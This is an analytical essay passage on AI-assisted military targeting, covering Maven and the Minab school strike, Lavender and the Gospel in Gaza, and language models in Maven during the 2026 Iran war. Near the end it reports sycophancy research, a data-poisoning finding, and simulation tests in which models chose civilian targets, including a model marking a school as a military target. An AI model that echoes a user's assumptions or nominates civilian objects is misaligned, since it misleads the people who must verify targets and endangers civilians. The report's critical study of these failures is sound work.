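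AI's causal role is therefore unproven. If Bloomberg's sources are right, the case combines stale data with overtrust. Maven would have passed on a false label unchanged, and staff would have taken its recommendation as better evidence than it was. The recommendation apparently drew on the target database, so an officer who compared the two would have found that they agreed, and could have mistaken this circular reporting for confirmation.

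Nothing in these accounts suggests that Maven pursued an objective its users didn't intend. But a database label is only a proxy for a building's present use. Software that treats the label as fact will misidentify a building whose use has changed since it was labeled, and better reasoning can't correct the error without newer information.

### Speed or stale records

Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) accepts that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence, but argues that it turned that intelligence into decisions with unprecedented speed and left fewer opportunities to verify it. On this reading, the Minab strike is the kind of result to expect when armed forces use fast software with old records. Völkerrechtsblog adds that "human error" is hard to separate from AI when the software shapes what people see and how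 they decide.

Some of the reported facts are consistent with a hurried human review. Bloomberg found that Maven cut the time needed to draw up proposed target lists from hours to minutes. Semafor's sources say that human reviewers would have looked over the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strikes. With roughly 1,000 suggested targets for the first day, a single team working for 48 hours without a break would have had less than three minutes for each. There is no public information on how many teams there were or how they divided the work.

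But slow checking had also failed. Reviewers had years before the war to correct the entry and didn't. A command that compiles its target list in minutes could use the hours it saves to check the list. If Central Command didn't, that was a decision about staffing and tempo, which the software made easier but did not require.

Semafor's sources take the opposing view, that humans failed to maintain the records and better software might have caught the mistake. Reviewers who noticed an anomaly could have requested a pixel-by-pixel computer vision comparison of satellite images to detect changes, but it is unclear whether anyone did. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic comparison with a public service such as Google Maps could flag doubtful sites for human review. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing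 to verify its intelligence. He also said targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism.

A 1999 strike that involved no AI supports this view. In May of that year, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, when they meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency. The embassy had moved three years earlier, but US databases still had its old address. *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets* calls the parallels with Minab uncanny.

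Its weakness is the assumption that someone would have used the better software. The image-comparison tool reportedly ran only when a reviewer already suspected a mistake. A reviewer looking at the old label had little reason to suspect one, so the tool probably would not have been run.

The evidence that stale records contributed to the strike is stronger than the evidence that speed did, because several news organisations traced the outdated entry and the note that should have corrected it. Those records explain how the school became a target. Speed may explain why nobody removed it in the final days, but the inquiry would have to show that reviewers had too little time for this site and that more time would have changed their decision. An AI system that inherits the same records will also draw on every other outdated entry in them, and could propose in one morning mistaken targets that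 human staff would have taken months to reach.

### Dates, no-strike lists and forced re-checks

The easiest safeguard is to show the date of the last observation beside every label. It has to be the observation date because the Minab entry had been through several reviews, and a "last reviewed" date might have made it look current. There is no public test of whether officers act on such dates. Under pressure, they may come to ignore an "observed 2019" tag if most entries on the list carry one.

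No-strike lists record places that forces must not attack, such as hospitals, schools and embassies. Software or staff compare each proposed target with the list and raise an alert if it matches. The check can work only for places listed at the right coordinates. In Belgrade it gave false reassurance because the list had the embassy at its former address. In Minab, the official database classed the building as military, so the no-strike list probably had no entry for it as a school, although the public record doesn't settle this. A missing entry produces no alert, which makes an omission error more likely.

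A forced re-check doesn't need an alert to trigger it. The system could block any target whose last observation is older than a set limit until someone examines a new image. Optional vetting doesn't guarantee that anyone will examine one. Forced re-checks would delay strikes, and a commander with hundreds of planned targets would be tempted to set a long limit or to let staff clear the block with one click.

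Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence at Minab shows a failure to take all the feasible precautions that international humanitarian law requires. Völkerrechtsblog would extend the duty to verify targets to cover the AI itself, so forces would also have to take precautions to ensure that the system is accurate and reliable.

Central Command has since tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws on Bloomberg, reports that the command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. It also uses more open-source information, which could reveal an overlooked school. But an enemy can add a false school to a public map, so analysts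 should investigate such a flag rather than accept it as proof.

The military has published no results that show whether the changes work. Useful evidence would include how many known schools and clinics the new checks catch when testers deliberately give those sites outdated labels, and how many false alarms the checks raise. The changes also don't fix the source of the problem, because Maven cannot correct the authoritative databases. Unless a person updates the master record, any other system that draws on it will still receive the old label.

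## Target nomination: the Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

At Minab, Maven reportedly nominated a building that the official database already listed as military. In Gaza, Israel has used AI to nominate targets that no analyst had proposed, including tens of thousands of individual people.

The Israeli military keeps a "target bank", a list of exact coordinates for the infrastructure and members of Hamas and Hezbollah. According to Dwoskin's 2024 investigation for The Washington Post, the bank used to fill slowly. Analysts had to confirm each finding with at least two independent sources, and then a senior officer and a military lawyer had to approve it. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts had produced 50 new targets a year in Gaza, and that the military's new software generated 100 a day.

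That software, called the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), searches a store of intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts, and proposes the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other military objects. One image-recognition tool searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging for a buried rocket. A former officer told the Post that such tools did a week's work in 30 minutes. An analyst is supposed to vet each proposal before a senior officer adds it to the bank.

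In November 2023 the Israeli military credited the Gospel with helping it bomb 12,000 targets. By mid-December Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), and the military claimed the system was reducing civilian casualties. The military has published nothing that would let outsiders test this claim, such as how many of the Gospel's proposals analysts rejected or how many strikes hit what the software had predicted.

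The second system, Lavender, estimates whether someone belongs to an armed group. Membership is much harder to verify than a patch of fabric, which an analyst can check in a second photograph.

### From known militants to a list of names

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, revealed the system in April 2024. It rests on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. Three people familiar with the systems later confirmed to the Post that Lavender scores people, and said that the military developed it in 2020. The Lieber Institute at West Point describes the method as supervised learning from labelled examples. It reportedly works in five steps:

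1. Staff supply data on people they already regard as members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.
2. The software learns which features those people share. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changing phones or addresses, or appearing in Hamas files can all raise a score.
3. It compares most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents with the examples and gives almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100.
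4. Officers choose a threshold, the rating above which a person becomes a potential target.
5. Everyone above the threshold goes on the list. At its longest, the list had about 37,000 names.

Errors can start in the training data. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender told +972 Magazine that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The data included civil defence workers and employees of the Internal Security Ministry, which Hamas ran as part of Gaza's government. A model trained on those labels will learn to flag people who communicate like government employees, possibly with high accuracy.

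A classifier also needs good examples of people who are not targets. An after-action report on the 2021 Gaza war by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America found a gap of this kind in the Gospel, because the military had kept data on what counted as a target but discarded the intelligence that analysts examined and rejected. The rejected cases are the most instructive because they looked suspicious enough to examine. A militant's brother, for instance, shares the militant's contacts and perhaps an address, and a model trained on few examples of such relatives has little basis for telling them apart from fighters.

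War changes what the features indicate. In peacetime, someone who changed phones every few months may have had something to hide. Once the bombing began, people lost their phones, lent them to relatives and fled their homes. The attack caused a distribution shift by making civilians resemble the militants in the training data.

A correct score can still be attached to the wrong person, because much of the data describes a phone and not its owner. A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. Human Rights Watch (2024) similarly found that four Israeli digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

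### Twenty seconds, or five hours

According to +972 Magazine's sources, officers at first treated Lavender as an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and judged 90 per cent of them to be affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One source, B., reported spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the voice on the phone was a man's, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. Two sources said that the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for one junior militant.

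The military denied most of this. In a statement printed in The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it said it used no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that its directives require analysts to verify every target independently, and that commanders weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike separately.

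The denial that any software makes such predictions is hard to believe. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of the data science centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. The speaker said the unit ranks the results and sets a threshold. +972 Magazine obtained footage of the lecture, in which the speaker didn't name Lavender but described the same method. In November 2023 the military also acknowledged using "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", according to an article in the AI Incident Database.

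The statement about independent checks is easier to reconcile with the officers' accounts because it describes what the directives require, while the officers describe what they did. Both can be true if units skipped the checks.

*What is Human in Judgment?*, by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, states in a footnote that reports of review within seconds were "likely incorrect" and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that human commanders accepted. The footnote cites only the Post investigation, which supports the claim about commanders better than the claim about speed.

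The Post reports that vetting a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender could take anywhere from three minutes to five hours. But it also reports that the military reduced the human-derived intelligence required to back each Lavender prediction from two pieces to one. At certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male. In the division responsible for Gaza, some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions at all. Reviews lasting only seconds were therefore probably not universal, but some officers quite likely worked that way, as B. said.

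The length of the list also suggests that thorough vetting was not universal. The target centre had about 300 soldiers. If all of them had spent 12 hours a day only on vetting, they would have needed more than seven weeks to give five hours to each of the 37,000 people on the list. At three minutes per person, they would have needed about six hours. Not everyone on the list came up for attack, so officers may have reserved the longer reviews for those who did.

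The 20 seconds B. described covered only the check on a target's identity, which is less than many retellings imply. Permission to bomb still depended on a separate look at civilian harm, so an officer didn't necessarily go from a name to a strike in 20 seconds. But only the identity check could have caught a wrongly listed man, and listening for a male voice could not do that.

+972 Magazine's sources disagree about how long the mass bombing of junior militants lasted. One said that it took place only in the first week or two and stopped mainly to save munitions. This is hard to reconcile with the report that the army approved the lists for general use about two weeks into the war. Another said that tens of thousands of names went into the tracking software a few weeks later, after ground troops had entered Gaza.

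### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) also reports a 20-second review, for what the military calls time-constrained targets. This may be the practice that B. described or a separate rule for fleeting opportunities. According to the investigation, Israel's systems routinely ran at confidence levels as low as 80 per cent. If that percentage was well calibrated, one in five people scored at 80 per cent would have been the wrong person, and the error rate would have been lower at higher scores.

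The largest new body of testimony comes from a documentary that The Guardian released online in December 2026. Its directors describe the project in Abraham and Szor (2026), *‘NAZA’*. They interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, and took the title from the military's acronym for expected civilian deaths. They report that in many strikes the intended target turned out not to be in the house. The film is only partly independent of the 2024 account, because Abraham also wrote that account and the directors had already published some of the testimony in earlier articles.

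According to i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA* (2026), the military objects that the interviews mainly cover early intelligence work and reveal little about how it approves strikes. The Guardian replies that some interviewees took part in final approval, and that it checked their testimony against leaked classified documents and other confidential sources. In *The Real “NAZA”*, written for the media-monitoring group HonestReporting, O'Donoghue (2026) accuses the directors of selective editing and unsubstantiated allegations. The examples include a shortened quotation from Israel's president and a claim about cases at the International Criminal Court. These objections don't address how officers vetted names, though they may damage the film's general credibility.

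The military now says that AI tools have never selected targets autonomously and that commanders decide whether to authorise strikes. This claim is narrower than its denial in 2024 and is consistent with the officers' accounts, which describe people approving names that software had proposed. i24NEWS notes that the military has yet to say how often officers overrode the tools. If about a tenth of Lavender's names were wrong, careful reviewers should have rejected at least that many. A rejection rate close to zero would support B.'s description of the job as a stamp of approval.

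*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, judges that the tools served speed more than accuracy, but cautions that outsiders can't fully verify the claims without access to the systems. Claims about Lavender's inner workings still can't be fully verified. There is better evidence that the rules on civilian deaths were loosened. Besides +972 Magazine's sources, numerous soldiers' testimonies collected by the Israeli group Breaking the Silence put the permitted number of civilian deaths at about 15 for a low-level Hamas member, and The New York Times reported 20.

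### What "90 per cent accurate" means

A classifier can be right about nearly everyone and still produce a list with many wrong names. In a hypothetical population of 1,000,000 people, 30,000 are combatants, so the base rate, the share of people who are combatants, is 3 per cent. Suppose a classifier flags 90 per cent of the combatants and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else.

- It lists 27,000 combatants (90 per cent of 30,000).
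- It also lists 9,700 other people (1 per cent of 970,000).

About 26 per cent of the 36,700 names are wrong. Because combatants are so rare in this population, even a tiny error rate among everyone else produces thousands of mistakes. The total happens to be close to Lavender's 37,000, but the example is not an estimate of Lavender's errors.

The same arithmetic does not apply to Lavender's reported 90 per cent. The staff who calculated that figure sampled people whom the software had already selected, so it measures precision, the share of listed names that are correct, and already reflects the base rate. Taken at face value, it means that about 3,700 of 37,000 names were wrong. If "90 per cent accurate" had instead meant that the software correctly classified 90 per cent of combatants and 90 per cent of civilians, the invented list would include 97,000 civilians, who would make up 78 per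 cent of it.

The definition of a correct answer is a stronger reason to doubt the 90 per cent figure than the sample size. With 300 names, chance would rarely shift the result by more than three or four percentage points. But +972 Magazine reports that the staff checked for "affiliation with Hamas", which is broader than membership of its military wing. If they counted a police officer on the Hamas government's payroll as a correct result, the list could score 90 per cent and still contain far more than 10 per cent civilians.

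The result also applied only to the conditions of the test. If only 10,000 of the million people in the invented example were combatants, the same classifier would list 9,000 of them and 9,900 non-combatants, so more than half the names would be wrong. Deaths and flight can lower the base rate like this during a war. A sample from the second week would not measure the effect of that drop or of officers moving the threshold.

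### The threshold as policy

B. told +972 Magazine that on days without enough targets, officers lowered the rating threshold and attacked people with lower ratings, under constant pressure from their superiors to supply more targets. He said that when they set the threshold low, police officers and civil defence workers began to appear on the list.

The table below shows how the effect might look in the invented population. The first row assumes a stricter threshold than before, and the last row assumes a looser one.

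| Threshold | Combatants found | Others wrongly flagged | Combatants on the list | Others on the list | Share of list that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 0.2% | 21,000 | 1,940 | 8% |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 27,000 | 9,700 | 26% |
| Low | 95% | 3% | 28,500 | 29,100 | 51% |

Moving from the middle threshold to the low one adds 20,900 names, of which 19,400, or 93 per cent, are not combatants. The officer who makes the change sees a longer list of suspects, each with a score, but nothing in the list shows which of the new names are combatants. An officer who remembers that the system is "90 per cent accurate" on average may apply that figure to the added names, for which it could be far too high.

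Lowering the threshold is a decision about how many civilians the army will accept on its target list, even though it looks like a technical adjustment. Armed forces usually leave a comparable decision, how many bystanders a strike may kill, to senior commanders. Peter Gersten, an American general who helped run the campaign against Islamic State, said a strike expected to kill 15 civilians required special permission from the head of US Central Command. The accounts of Lavender mention no equivalent permission for lowering the threshold. One source also described adding about 1,200 people to the tracking software on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen, and said senior levels did not make such decisions.

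Senior officers might not have noticed a drop in quality. According to the Post, an analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction, but the daily intelligence reports didn't tell commanders whether a finding came from an algorithm or from human sources. Reports that gave the origin, the score and that day's threshold would have let commanders see the standard drop. Checking whether a new sample of the people named belonged to the military wing after each change would also have let them see it.

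Misalignment at this stage comes from the combination of the label, the threshold and the demand for targets. The label is a proxy, because Lavender estimates how closely someone's data resembles the data of people whom the army calls operatives, while the legal question is whether that person is a lawful target. The threshold sets how close the resemblance must be for a person to be nominated. When commanders measure success by the number of targets, officers have a reason to lower the threshold, and each reduction adds people for whom the proxy is less reliable. Better software alone can't solve this, because officers can offset any gain in accuracy by lowering the threshold further.

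A targeting system can be misaligned even if it satisfies every user, because misalignment also covers a gap between a system's objective and what the law requires. Lavender may have been perfectly aligned with some commanders, who wanted many targets quickly and got them, but a system trained to count civil defence workers as operatives still has such a gap. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak go further and hold that Lavender violates international humanitarian law.

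Overtrust describes the officers' behaviour imperfectly. People who overtrust a machine usually don't realise it, but B. and others knew about the 10 per cent error rate and followed a procedure that accepted it. *What is Human in Judgment?* treats over-reliance as mainly a human error, except where standard procedures tell operators to follow recommendations without critical thought. If B.'s account is accurate, training officers to be more sceptical would have achieved little unless their orders also changed.

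### What the software did and what commanders ordered

The table divides the reported work between software and people. It draws on +972 Magazine and the Post, and the military disputes much of it.

| Step | Software | People |
|---|---|---|
| Defining a target | None | Made every member of the armed wings a target, whatever their rank |
| Listing | Scored residents and ranked them | Labelled the training examples and set the threshold |
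| Checking | Supplied the prediction | Reduced the human intelligence needed to confirm it |
| Locating | Sent an alert when a listed person entered a family home | Chose to attack people at home, often at night |
| Estimating civilian harm | Helped estimate how many people were present | Set how many deaths were acceptable |
| Choosing a weapon | None reported | Used unguided bombs against junior militants |

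The estimates of civilian harm were also flawed. One soldier told the Post about a program that counted the phones connecting to a nearby cell tower, estimated what share of a district's residents remained, and showed a green light if it was 25 per cent or less. The program didn't account for phones that were switched off or children without phones. If half the people still in a district had no working phone, a reading of 20 per cent would mean 40 per cent of the residents remained. In June 2025 +972 Magazine reported that the army was still declaring neighbourhoods empty with an algorithm it knew to be inaccurate, and that the resulting strikes had killed hundreds of civilians in a few weeks.

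A second invented example compares the harm from wrong nominations with the harm from the rules for attacking correct ones. An officer called A. described a typical target as one Hamas operative in a house with ten civilians. Suppose the air force bombs 100 such houses, everyone inside dies, and 10 of the 100 nominated people are actually civilians. The strikes kill 90 operatives and 1,010 civilians. A perfect classifier would have spared the ten wrongly chosen houses and the 110 people in them. The other 900 civilians would still have died, because they were in houses with correctly identified operatives.

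On those assumptions, the decision to bomb family homes accounts for about eight times as many civilian deaths as the classifier's mistakes. Real households and error rates varied, but the mistakes would have to be far more common than reported to cause more civilian deaths than the rules on where to strike and how many bystander deaths were allowed.

However, this calculation takes the number of strikes as given, and the software's main effect may have been to raise that number. In earlier wars, the army put a few dozen senior operatives through a long individual process before attacking them at home. It had not routinely tracked junior members, and no human staff could have searched the records of 2.3 million people for them in a few weeks. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI gave Israel's leaders the means to carry out their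 intent. The essay cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war, at which Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the air force had struck only 1,500 targets instead of 5,000. The chief of staff replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets.

That exchange suggests that a shortage of approved targets limited the bombing, and that software removed this limit by ending the shortage. But Netanyahu reportedly answered that he didn't care about targets and wanted buildings brought down. A government with that attitude might have bombed Gaza as heavily without Lavender, using less specific justifications. The public evidence isn't enough to determine how much less Israel would have bombed with a shorter list.

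The evidence that commanders could reverse the practice is clearer. Sources told +972 Magazine that by April 2024 the army had stopped mass-producing junior targets for strikes on homes, partly because of American pressure. The army's tracking software had also become less useful because most homes were damaged or destroyed and almost everyone had fled. None of the sources attributed the change to a correction in Lavender.

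## Decision support: the Maven Smart System and language models in the Iran war

After a target is nominated, someone has to decide how urgent it is, which weapon to use, who else might die and whether the attack would be lawful. US forces used the Maven Smart System to support decisions of this kind in the 2026 war against Iran.

### From a target to an order

Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) uses an account by The Economist's Shashank Joshi to explain who does this work. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets. A specialist called a weaponeer matches them with available munitions, a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of different strikes, and planners and operations staff turn the results into orders.

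Maven puts much of that work on one screen. In public Pentagon demonstrations described by CSIS, a user selects a detected target, compares nearby aircraft or other weapons, orders the strike and watches the result. An algorithm proposes and ranks the options, which the user can compare by time to strike, distance and fuel. The Decoder cites a Guardian report that the software also recommends which weapon to use, taking into account remaining stocks and past performance against similar targets, and automatically assesses whether a strike has a legal basis.

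The Pentagon's AI chief says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). Staff used to move detections between such systems by hand. That was slow and must have introduced copying errors, but it also gave several people a chance to notice something odd about a target.

Any ranking depends on what the software counts. Suppose a missile launcher is parked beside a busy workshop, and staff have three invented options.

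| Option | Time to strike | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Fighter with a large bomb | 6 minutes | 4 |
| Drone with a small missile | 15 minutes | 1 |
| The same drone, after the workshop closes | 5 hours | 0 |

The fighter ranks first on time alone. If the software counts each expected civilian death as 30 minutes of delay, the fighter scores 126 minutes and the immediate drone strike ranks first with 45. At five hours per death, waiting narrowly ranks first, with 300 minutes against 315 for the drone strike. The launcher might drive away during the wait, which is a legitimate reason to hurry. But someone has to choose how much delay each death counts for, and leaving civilian deaths out of the ranking sets that amount at zero.

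A separate check for civilians may rule out the worst options, but the software could still rank the deadliest permitted option first. That would be misalignment even if every calculation were correct, because commanders and the law require more than speed. There is no public account of how the operational version of Maven weighs expected civilian deaths.

### What the speed figures measure

The best-known claim about Maven is that 20 people can now do work that once took about 2,000. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven and a cell of roughly 20 people to match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the Iraq war that began in 2003, which had the benefit of more than 2,000 staff.

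The corps did this in exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which start with simulations and end with units firing live rounds at practice targets. Probasco's team observed one development exercise and interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors, many of whom had helped to build the system. The comparison also counts only the people in the targeting cell. It leaves out those who labeled the training images and maintained the data feeds, and the staff of at least 21 companies that had supplied software or AI services.

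*What is Human in Judgment?* cites Probasco for a hundredfold reduction in the time needed to target accurately, but Probasco's comparison of 20 people with 2,000 is about the number of staff needed for equal performance, not time.

The figures from the Iran war come from combat, but they count strikes. CSIS reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. It calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before, but doesn't say which earlier campaign it is using for comparison. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in a sworn declaration that the military had used AI to deploy over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours, according to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*. In September he told a conference that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to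 Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*.

If the three totals count the same thing, the pace fell to about 330 targets a day after the first day and stayed close to that. The first-day figure therefore probably includes many targets that staff had prepared before the war. It also depended on how many aircraft and missiles were in range, so it is poor evidence of how fast Maven can take a newly discovered target from detection to attack.

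Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, told CBS that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day used to take 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). If those 50 people worked ten eight-hour days, each strike received four hours of work. One person with AI has about 14 seconds per strike. Sankar was describing planning, so other staff may still check each target separately, but 14 seconds is too short for any scrutiny the planners used to give a target along the way.

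Army leaders hope to go faster still. Probasco reports a goal of 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to reject targets as well as to choose them. If a cell of 20 people divided the decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

None of these numbers measures how often the decisions were right. General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project at the 18th Airborne Corps and later led US Central Command, judged the developers by how efficiently the corps could target. That was a sensible way to run a software project, because contractors got no credit for features that didn't help soldiers. But efficiency is only a proxy for good targeting, and a team can improve it by removing a check that rarely finds a problem.

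Strike totals are also a poor proxy for winning a war. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, who says that armed forces use these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. Feldstein thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. Nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region. Former officials told O'Connor that the software had largely done what its makers programmed it to do. In Feldstein's account, the leaders were mistaken in assuming that enough efficient strikes would win the war.

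### Claude's place in the system

Language models were a late addition to Maven. In November 2024, Palantir announced that it would bring Claude, Anthropic's language model, to classified networks, where no other leading developer's models were then available. According to CSIS, Palantir's documentation describes three tools that run on language models. One works with documents that users upload, another provides assistants that can access an organisation's own information, and a third lets staff build and test new functions without writing code.

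Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Katrina Manson that the models help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop possible courses of action. They can also search thousands of image detections for patterns over time. An unnamed official at the agency credited language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from image recognition. CSIS gives no measurements to support either number.

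Accounts of Claude's role in choosing targets differ. The Washington Post reported that "the system" suggested hundreds of targets, issued their coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. Headlines such as The News International's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026) attributed much of this work to Claude. Defense One calls Claude an add-on, because Maven's fusion and damage-assessment functions are older than any large language model. It reports that Claude doesn't recommend targets directly, but coordinates other models and gives the user a simpler way to work with them.

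Both accounts can be accurate if "the system" means Maven as a whole. But even a model that only coordinates other software can influence which targets an officer considers. Suppose an officer asks which launchers threaten a base, and the model queries only four of six databases. The answer will omit anything recorded only in the other two, and the officer may not know that the model didn't query them.

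The public doesn't know what Claude contributed to any particular strike. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doesn't know what role it played at Minab. That is believable, since a company can probably see little of what users do with its model on a classified network.

The Pentagon removed Claude from Maven after a contract dispute with Anthropic. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports Michael's view that Maven users like newer versions of ChatGPT much better and find xAI's Grok "way faster". Sankar adds Google's models and open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron to the list, and says that people who build AI applications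 choose the model they want.

Michael's case for using several models is sound, because a military that depends on one supplier has no ready replacement if that supplier falls behind or withdraws. But each model makes different mistakes, and staff who had learned where Claude tended to go wrong must now learn where the new models do. Sankar said that the change had "no operational impact", which presumably means that the work continued. His statement does not show that the new models' answers are as accurate as Claude's.

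Many users are also new to Maven. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September, so at least half had used it for less than nine months. Some managers are pushing staff to use AI more. One official told Vincent that nobody on the team may bring in a product without running it through AI at least once. The rule applied to general office tools, not Maven, and was meant to make people learn, but it may also lead them to believe that a document is safer once AI has processed it.

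### How language models go wrong

An image detector gives each box a score, but a language model writes sentences, and a false sentence usually reads as smoothly as a true one. *What is Human in Judgment?* notes that AI errors now often take the form of plausible but false outputs rather than obvious failures. The model generates text piece by piece, based on what is likely to follow given its training and the request. "The building has housed a naval command since 2013" may come from a file, or the model may have produced it because naval buildings often house commands. Even if the output links to a source document, someone still has to open it to check the claim.

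A false report during the Iran war shows how far such an error might spread. In spring 2026 an intelligence report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began planning a response. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) cites sources who say the report was false and that AI had been used for it. The case doesn't establish that a language model invented the cargo, and such errors are hard to trace because an invented detail looks the same as a repeated rumour in a finished report.

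Language models also tend to agree with the person asking, which researchers call sycophancy. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often prefer answers that match what they already think. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found this tendency in all five AI assistants tested. This is misalignment in the strict sense, because the training uses approval as a proxy for correctness. An officer who writes "confirm that this is a command post" may get a better-argued case that it is one than an officer who asks "what is this building?", even if both attach the same file. The first officer's answer then looks like a second opinion, although it partly repeats the assumption in the question.

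Another problem is that a decision-support system may leave out an option. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a decision made by Houston Cantwell, now a retired brigadier general, in Afghanistan in 2010. He was flying one of two F-16s above an Army convoy when gunmen in a town attacked it with rockets and machine guns. Bombing the buildings would have been lawful, but Cantwell judged that the fire wasn't doing much damage and that 500-pound bombs would wreck the surrounding houses. The two pilots held off, and a gunship dealt with the gunmen 15 minutes later.

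A tool asked which available aircraft could hit those buildings soonest would have ranked the F-16s first. Reaching Cantwell's answer would have required checking whether the attack was urgent at all. Older ranking software has this problem too, but a language model can make a short list more persuasive by giving good reasons for each entry, so an officer may not consider options that aren't on it.

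The wording of a request can also change the answer. Jesse Crifasi, a retired Army targeting officer, gives the example of "destroy" in an article for the Modern War Institute. In US doctrine, destroying a target means stopping it from performing its main function for the rest of the mission. A general-purpose model may interpret the word in its everyday sense, and so suggest more force than the order requires, or too little for the effect to last. Crifasi was writing about models such as Meta's Llama, and the strongest models of late 2026 can very likely give the correct definition. They could still fail to apply it when someone in a hurry uses the word loosely.

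Requests can also contain assumptions. "List the military targets in this block" presupposes that there are some. Staff can easily check for this by also making the neutral request "list what is in this block" and comparing the answers.

An enemy might try to exploit these weaknesses. In PBS's *The Hidden Dangers of AI in Modern Warfare* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, cites Anthropic's finding that about 250 altered documents can be enough to change a model's behaviour. Models trained on public web text are exposed to this kind of tampering, but a detector trained on the military's own images mostly isn't.

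### Models choosing targets in tests

The most detailed public test is Drinkall (2025), *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*. It placed GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 in 90 simulated crises across three regions. The models acted as agents and chose targets over several turns. Drinkall measured how often they chose civilian or dual-use objects and how many civilian casualties they would accept.

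All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates ranging from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. Llama 3.1 selected an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 selected 0.90. The models also tolerated more harm as a crisis went on, with the average value on Drinkall's measure of accepted civilian casualties rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

The absolute numbers are out of date because all three models are now far behind the best ones. The test also had models make a decision that US policy reserves for people, and it used ordinary commercial versions without military instructions or a targeting database. The gap between models matters more for Maven, because whoever builds an application now has some say in which model it uses. The rise over time also matters more, because a model that behaves well on the first request of a test may behave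 differently near the end of a long planning session.

IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026) reports that, in a newer test modelled on recent events, the evaluation company Vals AI found that Claude Opus 5.5, a current model, marked an Iranian primary school as a military target in 69 to 72 per cent of simulated trials. The higher figure came from simulations styled as a video game.

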